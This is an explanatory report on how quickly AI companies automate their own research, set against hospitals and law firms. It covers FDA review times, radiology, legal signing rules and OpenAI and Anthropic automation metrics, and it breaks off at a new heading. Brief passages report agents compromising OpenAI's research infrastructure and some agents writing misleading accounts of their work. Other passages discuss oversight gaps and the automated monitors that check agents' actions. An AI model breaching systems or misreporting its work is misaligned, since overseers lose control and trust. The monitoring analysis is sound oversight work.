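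Customers also find expensive models useful for other work. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, published in December 2026, looks at how often business users choose the company's large reasoning models. Between April and November, weekly requests to these models per active user rose 3.5-fold, while all requests rose 1.4-fold. Engineering and IT staff chose them more often than administration and sales staff did. But the share of messages that people in research departments sent to these models was only 1.18 times that of the average business user. These researchers work at all kinds of companies, and the study measures requests rather than what users would pay, so it is only weak evidence about AI labs.

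A second objection is that total savings may be much larger in low-paid jobs. If a lab employs 3,000 researchers at $1 million a year, replacing all of them saves at most $3 billion a year. If three million people work in customer service at $40,000 a year, agents that did a tenth of their work would save $12 billion a year. The lab would have to share that saving with its customers, whereas it would keep everything it saved on its own staff. But if it kept just a quarter of the $12 billion, it would earn as much as it could save by replacing every researcher, so savings on pay alone are a poor reason for a lab to start with research.

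Researchers' pay can also be small compared with the cost of the compute they control. A team of ten might cost $10 million a year and use $100 million of experiment compute. Agents that replaced all ten people for free would cut the team's budget by only 9%. If the agents wasted a tenth of the compute on worse experiments, they would cancel out that saving.

The same arithmetic helps explain the exceptional pay offers. A researcher who makes $10 billion of compute 2% more productive is worth $200 million a year to the lab. High pay therefore partly reflects how much a poor replacement could cost the lab.

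### Speed, hiring and rising pay

Labs probably care more about speed than about saving on pay, because they compete for the lead. If overtaking the leading company is worth $40 billion a year, as in the earlier example, doing it one month sooner is worth about $3.3 billion. Paying 3,000 researchers $1 million each for a year would cost less, at $3 billion.

An agent doesn't always finish a single task sooner. In the six-hour example, if the agent runs for an hour before the researcher spends an hour checking, the task takes 5.9 hours on average instead of 6, because she so often has to redo it herself. Most of the gain comes from running several agents in parallel. Four such tasks take 19.6 hours of her time instead of 24, and she can do other work while the agents run. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once.

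OpenAI's hiring also suggests that saving on pay is not its main aim. In the last three months of 2025 it hired more than 60 foreign specialists, more than in the previous quarter, despite a $100,000 fee per H-1B work visa application and Altman's stated intention to slow hiring. In the summer of 2025 it expected share-based pay to rise by about $3 billion a year until 2030, well past March 2028, its target date for an automated AI researcher. That forecast came before the company announced the target, so it may have changed.

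Pay can keep rising while agents take over more tasks, if the remaining tasks still need people. Jones's model shows how. Let g be the share of research tasks that machines do, and let C be how many times as much they get done per dollar as people would. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5,

people's share of research spending = 1 / (1 + (g / (1 − g)) × C^(−½))

Suppose machines do 60% of the tasks. If they are no cheaper than people (C = 1), people receive 40% of the spending. If they are a hundred times as cost-effective, people receive 87%, because the machines' tasks now cost very little and the lab spends the rest of its budget on the human work that limits its progress. The lab can use that money to hire more people, but if good researchers are scarce, much of it will go to higher pay. People's share becomes small only when machines can do nearly everything. With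 99% of tasks automated and the same cost advantage, people receive about 9%.

This depends on tasks being hard to substitute for each other. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labour markets in developing economies, applies the same distinction to AI and workers. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, cheaper AI raises the demand for labour, and if it is above 1, the two are substitutes. It uses values from 0.8 to 1.6, which cover both cases, because nobody has measured the elasticity for AI in Latin America.

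Higher pay also increases the incentive to automate the remaining tasks. But agents seldom succeed at many of these tasks, such as choosing what to put into a large training run, and their work takes a long time to check. If checking an agent's plan takes a researcher as long as making one herself, the agent saves her no time, so its plan isn't worth paying for however high her salary is.

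## Why can AI be put to use faster in an AI company than in a hospital or a law firm?

An AI company can give its researchers a new model without waiting for outside approval. A hospital usually has to wait for a regulator to clear software that reads X-rays, and a law firm needs a licensed lawyer to answer for whatever the software writes. A system equally good at all three jobs would therefore come into use at very different times in the three workplaces.

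### From a working model to daily use

Researchers at an AI company usually use a new model in the same coding tool as the last one, so most of them only have to select it from a menu. The company's managers and security staff decide who may run the model and on which machines. If an agent ruins an experiment, the company bears the loss itself.

Before a hospital can use the model to read scans, a manufacturer has to turn it into a product with a stated medical purpose and, in the United States, satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The hospital then tests the product on its own scans, connects it to the image archive and patient records, and decides who signs the reports.

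A law firm can buy a drafting tool without a regulator's permission, but its partners have to make sure the tool keeps clients' files confidential, and some clients insist on giving consent first.

| | AI company: research agent | Hospital: software that reads scans | Law firm: software that drafts court filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | Managers and security staff | The FDA, then the hospital | Partners, sometimes clients |
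| Who is liable for a mistake | Mostly the company, which also suffers the loss | The doctor who signs, the hospital, perhaps the manufacturer | The lawyer who signs, and the firm |
| What staff have to connect | Code, chips and logs, which the previous model already used | Scanners, image archive, patient records | Document store, legal databases, client files |
| Time to daily use | Hours to weeks | One to three years | One month to a year |

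The times in the last row are rough assumptions, but there are better figures for FDA review times. Most AI devices reach the market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The median review for a standard application of this kind took 170.5 days, according to *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, a count by the consultancy Innolitics. Reviews of the two new kinds of device took 328 and 485 days.

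Each new version of a device can face the same delay. The FDA reviews a fixed version and generally requires another filing if the manufacturer later changes it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). If AI companies release a new model every three months, a product that spends 170 days in review is almost two models behind when the hospital gets it. Since 2022, the law has let manufacturers avoid some filings by describing planned changes in advance. Innolitics counted 12 such plans in a quarter in which the FDA authorised 86 AI devices.

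The long delay applies to software that makes or strongly influences a diagnosis. Hospitals can adopt other kinds of AI much faster. American law doesn't treat software for administration or record-keeping as a medical device, so a hospital can automate its billing without asking the FDA.

### Radiology ten years after the prediction

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to Knowable Magazine, he expected computers to replace them within five years. There were good reasons for the prediction. Mousa points out in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that radiology has digital images, tasks based on recognising patterns, and clear benchmarks. People now give similar reasons for expecting AI research to be automated early.

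AI for radiology already exists. CheXNet, a model from 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. The FDA's list of authorised AI devices, which the agency warns is incomplete, had 1,614 entries after its September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs. At the end of March, 76% of the listed devices were for radiology, according to RT Medical.

The number of practising radiologists in the United States rose by about 12% between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. The population grew almost as fast. The number of training positions rose by about a third between 2010 and 2025.

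Radiologists' pay has risen too. They earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, the third-highest of any medical specialty, in a survey reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*. Another 2026 survey, by the doctors' network Doximity, put their average at $610,000, up 6.6% in a year when doctors' pay overall rose 2%, according to RT Medical. The headcount data ends in 2022, so it doesn't show the effect of the newest systems, but the pay figures suggest that hospitals are still competing for radiologists.

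### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Hospitals are slower to use AI partly for technical reasons. Most radiology models look for one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them for a day's work. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of scans. Accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose scans the developers didn't use, and one model mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

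Hospitals have trusted good test results before and been misled. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and by 2010 American clinics used it for about 74% of them. A study of 430,000 mammograms found that doctors at clinics with the software ordered 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. There is also little evidence for current products. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only 0.3% of the cleared radiology tools had a registered trial that followed patients forward in time.

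The law adds a separate barrier. The FDA distinguishes software that assists a doctor, who still has to read the scan and sign the report, from software that works alone. The developer of an autonomous tool has to show, among other things, that the tool will reject any scan it can't read reliably. IDx-DR, which detects eye damage caused by diabetes, is one of the few tools that meet this standard. Clinics may use it only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed with that damage, and it must reject photographs that are blurred or too dark.

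Insurers can block a product that the FDA has approved. Some malpractice policies cover a diagnosis only if a licensed doctor has reviewed it, because one software fault could harm many patients at once. The company behind IDx-DR deals with this by paying for damage caused by the software's mistakes, provided the clinic followed the FDA's conditions.

Rules for general-purpose models are less settled. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that the FDA didn't appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, although Innolitics describes UpDoc as a cleared device that uses a language model. The FDA has since asked for comments by 19 October on how it should regulate such devices, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*.

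Rising demand for scans would keep radiologists busy even without these barriers. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. Nobody lost their job, because doctors ordered more scans. In the United States, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

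A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest went on work such as supervising examinations, teaching and talking to other doctors. If AI did all the interpreting, and the other work grew in line with the number of scans, each radiologist could handle at most

1 / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.56 times as many scans

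If the number of scans then rose by 60%, hospitals would need 1.6 / 1.56, or about 2% more radiologists. However, this result depends heavily on the 36% figure. Radiologists who work remotely probably spend far more of their time on images. If that share were 80%, each could handle five times as many scans, and the same growth in demand would require only a third as many radiologists.

Health officials disagree about which barrier matters most. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that his hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulation allowed it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that Jack Brunner, the head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called this unrealistic and unhelpful. If Katz is right,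 hospitals would automate quickly once the law changed. The weak results outside test conditions support Brunner, at least for the older, single-purpose models that hospitals have tried.

An AI company faces few of the legal barriers that hospitals and law firms do, but it may face the same technical problem. An agent that does well on a benchmark can fail on a private codebase, just as a radiology model can fail at a new hospital. However, the company can discover the failure in an afternoon and try a corrected agent the next day.

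### A licence and a signature

American states allow only licensed lawyers to represent clients in court or give them legal advice. The limits differ between states, but an AI system can't hold a licence in any of them. A company that sells a chatbot's legal advice to the public therefore risks legal action for unauthorised practice of law. A lawyer may use the same chatbot for a first draft, because the lawyer remains responsible for the result.

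A lawyer who signs a filing in federal court certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers relied on ChatGPT and cited court decisions that didn't exist. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. In 2025, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations from one set of cases were invented. The same year, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over false citations.

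The fines are small for a large firm, but removal from a case and public embarrassment can do far more harm. Firms therefore have a strong reason to have a person check every filing.

Better software could reduce some of this checking. A program can look up whether a cited decision exists, much as a test checks whether code runs, but deciding whether it supports the argument takes judgement. A model that never invented cases would make lawyers faster, but the law would still require a licensed person to sign the filing.

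Confidentiality and billing also slow adoption in law firms. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers need a client's informed consent before they put confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter. It also said that lawyers who charge by the hour may bill only for the time they spend. If a lawyer who charges $500 an hour cuts a six-hour job to two hours, the firm loses $2,000 in fees unless it finds other work or changes its prices. An AI lab that saves a researcher four hours gets more research done.

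### What counts as using AI

Survey estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely, partly because the questions differ. For much of 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". About 10% said yes that autumn. The bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, and by the end of the year the figure was about 18%. Much of the increase came from the new wording, since a shop that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

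In a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey published in November 2025, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. The respondents were mostly from larger companies, while the Census Bureau's sample includes many very small ones. Only 23% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation was scaling up the use of agents anywhere in the business.

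None of these questions measures how much work AI does. A firm may count as a user for years before it lets AI finish a job without a person. Figures for radiology have the same limitation. Mousa cites an estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI in some way in 2024, and a later survey in which only 19% of those testing or using it reported a high degree of success.

### Friction inside AI companies

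AI companies have delays of their own, and the largest may be human review. At OpenAI, agents worked fewer hours than people did until June 2026. By mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to OpenAI, and by October the figure was 5.7. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to review an hour of an agent's work. Reviewing everything would take each researcher 80 minutes a day if agents did one eight-hour day of work per researcher, but 7.6 hours, nearly the whole workday, if they did 5.7.

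In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues describe the danger as an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They argue that agents could widen the gap by producing more work than people can review and by leaving researchers with less first-hand knowledge of the code. But agents could also narrow it, because a company can watch them continuously, which human employees wouldn't accept.

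A person's approval isn't always a reliable check. In a 2004 trial described by Mousa, specialists who read mammograms with software prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68%. Many of those given prompts apparently assumed that a film without one showed no cancer. Researchers who approve dozens of correct results a day may become careless in the same way.

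Companies can use another model to monitor the agents, which costs less than human review. Suppose a lab has 2,000 researchers, each uses $2,400 worth of agents a day, and a monitoring model adds 5% to the bill. Over 250 working days, the monitor costs $60 million. If each researcher starts 20 agent sessions a day and the monitor flags one in 200, staff have to investigate 200 flags a day. At half an hour each, that would occupy about 12 people full-time. These figures are invented, but they suggest a frontier lab can afford to monitor its agents.

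The delay caused by monitoring may matter more than its cost. If the monitor takes five seconds to approve each command before it runs, an agent that gives 1,000 commands waits about 83 minutes in total. A lab can avoid the delay by checking commands after they run, but then it may discover a harmful action too late to stop it.

Security problems can also stop work altogether. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It restored the service with many more restrictions, and research teams had to reorganise their work around them. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Until 6 August, most of the computing power its Astra-class models used in reinforcement learning experiments went to testing the new safeguards. The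 restrictions on where staff could run Astra followed on 7 August, after early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

The two-week pause ended in August, although some other work stayed paused for longer. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the summer's restrictions did not permanently stop its development of new models. The pause was also short compared with a typical FDA review, which takes 170 days, and it applied to training certain models, not to all use of agents.

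The main difference from a hospital is that an AI company can usually relax a rule that slows its use of AI if it made the rule itself, whereas a hospital can't decide to skip the FDA. Competition also gives the company a reason to relax such rules. Chan and colleagues point out that a company may be able to oversee its agents properly and still decide not to because of the cost.

Laws have so far done little to slow AI companies' use of their own models. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those internal risks. But the law doesn't require developers to get the state's permission before their researchers start using a model. The European Union's AI Act largely exempts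 research, testing and development done before a model's release.

Governments could add stronger rules. Chan and colleagues say policymakers may have to consider options such as requiring a minimum level of human involvement in AI research. Kahn reports that Pachocki, of OpenAI, has called for mandatory safety rules as well as a voluntary slowdown. If AI companies needed outside approval before using their AI systems internally, they would face some of the delay that hospitals face now.

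### A day or a decade

People who expect AI to take over AI research very quickly think AI companies will automate work almost as soon as it can be automated. One estimate is that a lab whose agents could do 99% of its research would have them doing it in about a day, unless it deliberately slowed down.

Sceptics reply that no business changes that quickly. Employment law makes large redundancies slow, staff resist losing their jobs, and companies often wait for people to leave instead of dismissing them. On this view, even a fast transition would take about ten years, give or take five. A common example is the legal work in selling a house. Existing models could probably do most of the identity checks and document reading, but solicitors haven't replaced their staff with them.

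The estimate of a day is less strange if the lab has been handing tasks to agents all along. Suppose that AI research consists of 100 tasks, that agents become able to do another one every 11 days, and that researchers need two weeks to start delegating each new task. At any time, only one or two tasks that agents can do are waiting to be delegated, compared with about 33 in an organisation that needs a year for each task. The lab doesn't have to reorganise everything when agents become able to do the 99th task, because agents already do nearly all the others.

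The lab can also use agents without first dismissing anyone. Employment law can delay savings on pay for months while the agents are already doing the work. The sceptics' argument therefore applies better to the number of jobs than to the share of research that AI does.

But the estimate of a day doesn't include the time needed to find out whether an agent is reliable. If an agent fails in a fraction f of cases, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that f is below 1%, a lab needs about 300 successes in a row, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A lab with enough chips can run 300 five-minute experiments in a day. But it might make only four decisions a year about frontier training runs, so 300 of those would take 75 years. Even showing with the same confidence that the agent fails less than 20% of the time would take 14 successes in a row, or three and a half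 years.

A lab could shorten this delay by testing the agent on smaller runs or on past decisions, if it trusts those tests to predict results at full scale. It could also accept the risk. The delay is therefore likely to be days or weeks for coding and small experiments, and possibly years for the largest decisions. OpenAI says people still decide whether to scale, pause or release its systems.

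### Being able and being used

Easier adoption only shortens the wait between AI becoming good enough at research and a lab using it. If a lab needs one month to start using a capable system and a hospital needs two years, research is automated first only if AI becomes able to do it less than 23 months after it can do the hospital's task. If AI becomes able to do research five years after it can do the hospital's task, the hospital's task is automated first, even with FDA regulation.

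Many employers outside the AI industry can also adopt AI with little friction. Machines already make 94% of content moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram, according to Mousa. Companies have also adopted AI quickly in customer support and translation. Programmers don't need a licence, and an ordinary software company can often switch to a new model as soon as it goes on sale. A frontier lab's own staff may get that model a few weeks or months earlier, but that lead is small compared with their lead over doctors and courtroom lawyers.

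## How much of the work inside AI companies has been automated so far?

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to measure AI's share of their research. OpenAI estimates how often its agents finish a task without help, and Anthropic estimates how much of its work Claude leads. Neither figure measures how much faster the company improves its models as a result. The best evidence on speed is METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

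### How OpenAI decides that an agent has succeeded

In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of the share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The tasks are real requests from the company's researchers, so they are closer to daily work than a benchmark is. But a real request has no answer key, so an AI classifier judges the results. The method in OpenAI's September report has roughly four steps:

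1. Group the tasks by how long a person would probably need.
2. Look for evidence of how each task really turned out.
3. Record a success or a failure, and leave the task out if the outcome is uncertain.
4. Count how often a person had to intervene.

The September and November success rates aren't directly comparable. In September, a task could count as a success even if a person had helped, while the November figures are for agents working alone.

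Leaving out uncertain cases can distort the result. If the classifier can judge only 60 of 100 tasks and finds that 28 succeeded, the measured success rate is 47%. The true rate for all 100 could be from 28% to 68%, depending on how many of the other 40 succeeded.

The classifier can also be wrong. If agents complete 30% of their tasks, and the classifier correctly labels 90% of the successes but also labels 20% of the failures as successes, the measured success rate would be 41%. Mislabelling failures is a real risk because some agents have written misleading accounts of their work.

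Infobae notes OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. In an invented example, agents succeed at 70% of monitoring tasks and 15% of coding tasks, and do not improve at either. In March, researchers give them 20 monitoring tasks and 80 coding tasks, so the overall success rate is 26%. By October, researchers have learned what agents are good at and give them 60 monitoring tasks and 40 coding tasks, which raises the rate to 48%.

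The figures could also understate how much the agents improved, if the tasks within each group became harder. OpenAI found that researchers handed over longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on. Tests with a fixed set of tasks avoid this problem, and scores on those have risen a lot too, so changes in delegation probably don't explain the whole increase.

### Why some coding tasks have low success rates

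How often AI agents succeed depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines success rates from OpenAI's report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Some categories are much broader than others, and they may overlap.

| Work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
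| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs finished models and delivers their answers to users. Its position at the bottom is surprising, because programming is language models' strongest skill and analysis is supposed to be harder to automate.

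One likely reason is that this kind of code has to be right in every part, whereas a summary with one weak paragraph is still useful. The code must give correct answers, run fast, fit into the chips' memory and work with a large private codebase. Launching a training run is similar, because one wrong setting can ruin it. An agent that gets each of ten settings right 90% of the time gets all ten right only about 35% of the time.

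Human working time is also a poor measure of difficulty. Someone who watches a training run for four hours spends most of that time waiting, so a four-hour monitoring task may be much easier than a four-hour programming task.

The classifier probably also detects some failures more often than others. Code that crashes leaves an error in the log, but if an agent misreads an experiment, nothing may go wrong until somebody builds on the result weeks later. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than agents at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, which suggests that the rates overstate how well agents do at analysis and communication.

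Finally, researchers may give agents harder coding tasks than they would give a colleague, because a failed attempt takes little of their own time, so the low rates don't show that agents write code badly in general. Still, the rates suggest that engineering in AI research is far from fully automated, even though most forecasters expected AI to take over engineering first.

### Who had the ideas for the new models

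OpenAI's researchers say they came up with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and that models helped carry them out. The exceptions were some pretraining ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, which researchers developed in conversation with Codex.

These are personal recollections, and credit is hard to divide when an idea develops over a long conversation. A researcher may remember recognizing a good suggestion but forget that an agent made it. She may also credit an agent with an idea that she had given it earlier. And she names only the successful ideas, so her account leaves out how many useless suggestions she read to find them.

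The answers agree with evidence from a second company, Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR's findings there as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### What it means for Claude to lead a quarter of the work

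Anthropic's R&D Automation Index applies Epoch AI's six-level scale to records of the company's work, including internal Slack messages. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised.

Anthropic's own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work and the lack of standard methods. A model might recognise its own contribution more easily than a decision people made in a meeting, which would never appear on Slack.

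The rise from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how much the work has changed. A task counts as AI-led only once AI does most of it, so the index would rise sharply if AI's share of many tasks grew from just under half to just over half.

Anthropic also monitors its agents for safety, almost entirely automatically. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. According to Mint, a monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Each week, a second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automatic review, and people saw about 50 of them.

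Anthropic has also published how it used its research compute in one week of July. Safety work received about 6% of the total, but about 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out. Soni writes in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that these figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted work that helps safety and capability equally as capability work. If safety research were much harder to hand to agents, its share of the compute for AI-led research would probably be lower than its share of the total. But compute is a poor measure of how well agents do safety research.

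### The share of code that AI writes

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. At Google, AI generates half of all new code, according to a company figure that Chan and colleagues cite in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*.

AI's share of code can rise without people writing any less. If an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day still writes 100 while her agent adds 400, AI's share is 80%. Anthropic's engineers also ship about eight times as much code as they did before 2026, so an AI share of "more than 80%" could mean that they write either more or less code by hand than before. If they still wrote 20% of the code, they would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as before, and if they wrote 5%, they would be writing 0.4 times as much.

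Some of the extra code may have little value, such as tests that nobody would have paid a person to write. Anthropic's figure covers only merged code, so a person or a program accepted it, but a line that changes the colour of a chart counts as much as one that makes training faster.

### Why a share of the work isn't a speed-up

The formula for faster coding also applies to Anthropic's index. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads now takes no time at all, and everything else takes as long as before. Research would then be

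1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast

Claude also collaborates on roughly another 64% of the work. Suppose it makes that part 1.5 times as fast, and the last 10% stays the same:

1 / (0.10 + 0.64/1.5) ≈ 1.9 times as fast

Both results fit the published index. The true figure could be lower than either, because people need time to supervise the tasks Claude leads and the formula leaves out time spent waiting for experiments.

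Agents' running time is no better as a measure of speed. At OpenAI, it was about 11 times as high in October as in May. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, about an earlier figure, that 3.1 times as much agent work doesn't mean 3.1 times as much scientific output. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more compute by then, which allows more experiments whether people or agents design them.

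### How much faster the models are improving

Measuring the pace of AI progress directly requires testing the models themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep their own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. For example, if the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast.

As late as September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace. METR studied the company for 11 weeks between August and October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimates vary a good deal with the method.

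| Measure | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's version of the index, since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other labs' models included | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI's version of the index, since August 2025 | About 1.2 times |

The third and fourth rows come from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The last row compares 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's index with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The periods overlap and the indexes differ, so the comparison is rough.

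METR's and Anthropic's results conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, estimated an increase of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Increases of 1.5 and 1.7 times are less than a doubling, and METR's interval also includes values below two.

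According to METR, the estimate could be too high because the index consists of tasks that a computer can check easily, which agents improve at fastest. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But future progress could be faster than the estimate if agents take over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the following 12 months, but wasn't confident about that.

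Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the decision, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. He also said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

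METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and says researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. His objection is about the compute used for research, which isn't the same as the compute used to train a finished model. If agents make researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. He uses a model in which

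pace of progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

with both inputs set to 1 at the start. If labour and compute both double, the pace doubles. But if labour alone had doubled, the pace would have risen only 1.46 times, so AI's direct contribution is less than half of the increase. If compute had stayed the same, AI would have had to multiply research labour by about 3.5 to double the pace.

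The argument depends on an assumption about how much Anthropic expanded its research compute. It also treats the extra compute as a separate cause, although the company may have bought it only because agents could use it. In that case, AI also partly caused that share of the speed-up.

Researchers' own estimates are hard to believe when put into the same formula. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff put their productivity with the best internal model at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Twelve times as much labour with no extra compute would make progress 3.9 times as fast, about twice METR's estimate. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because individual productivity gains aren't the same as company-wide gains. For example,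 an engineer who finishes 12 times as many tasks may be doing tasks that weren't worth her time before.

In its other report that day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

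### Research compared with other departments

These figures cover only research and engineering, so they can't show whether AI research is more automated than other work. The most direct comparison available is between departments at OpenAI, where lawyers and recruiters can use the same agent as researchers.

In June 2026, OpenAI reported how much the median user's output, in tokens, had grown since November 2025.

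| Department | Growth in use, November 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Research | 56 times |
| Customer support | 32 times |
| Engineering | 27 times |
| Legal | 13 times |

Research kept its lead over the summer. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports 124-fold growth since December for the typical research employee.

An insurance company may use fewer agents than an AI lab because it gets new models later, pays for every token or has cautious managers. Those reasons don't explain why OpenAI's lawyers use fewer agents than its researchers, because both groups have the same employer and the same tools. Professional duties still make it somewhat harder for lawyers to use agents, but the gap can't be due only to AI companies having better access to AI.

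However, engineers switched to agents earlier than most of their colleagues, so their token use had less room to grow. If the median engineer used more than about twice as many tokens as the median researcher in November, engineers were still ahead in June even though their use grew more slowly. Token use also grew faster in customer support than in engineering, but that doesn't mean agents are better at support than at programming.

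The number of tokens it takes to save an hour of work also varies between jobs. An agent may write 100,000 tokens while debugging to save a researcher one hour, but only 500 to find a problem in a contract and save a lawyer the same amount of time. If so, legal work could be just as automated as research while using a tiny fraction of the tokens. Researchers can also start many agents at once and let them run overnight, whereas a lawyer has a limited number of contracts to check.

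Engineering and coding was the largest category of Codex use among data science and research staff, while general office work was the largest among staff in finance and business operations, marketing and operations. Codex began as a coding tool, which may explain part of research's lead.

Usage figures show that OpenAI's researchers have changed their working habits more in this period than its lawyers have, but they can't show how much of either job an agent could do alone. Measuring that would require success rates for legal and financial tasks, using the same classifier and the same rules about human help. Lawyers and accountants would also need to check whether the classifier was right.

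Chan and colleagues recommend tracking several measures together, because each has different weaknesses. The measures include how researchers divide their time, how many researchers a company employs, and how much of its research budget goes to computing rather than people. A company could collect the same figures for its legal or finance department. If agent use rose in both research and that department, but only the researchers spent less time on the work itself, that would be much better evidence that automation was further along in research.

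The lead in usage may also be short. Between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of non-developers using Codex each week grew 189-fold at OpenAI's customer organisations and 137-fold among individual users. The number of developers grew more slowly in both groups. Non-developers started from very low numbers, but the tool had already spread well beyond the people it was designed for.

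## Which other kinds of work could be automated sooner?

Customer support, translation, routine programming and mathematics are the strongest candidates for being automated sooner than AI research. People do all of them on a computer, and each has something that makes it easier to automate than AI research, such as simpler tasks, more examples to learn from or results that are easier to check.

### Customer support and the companies that rehired

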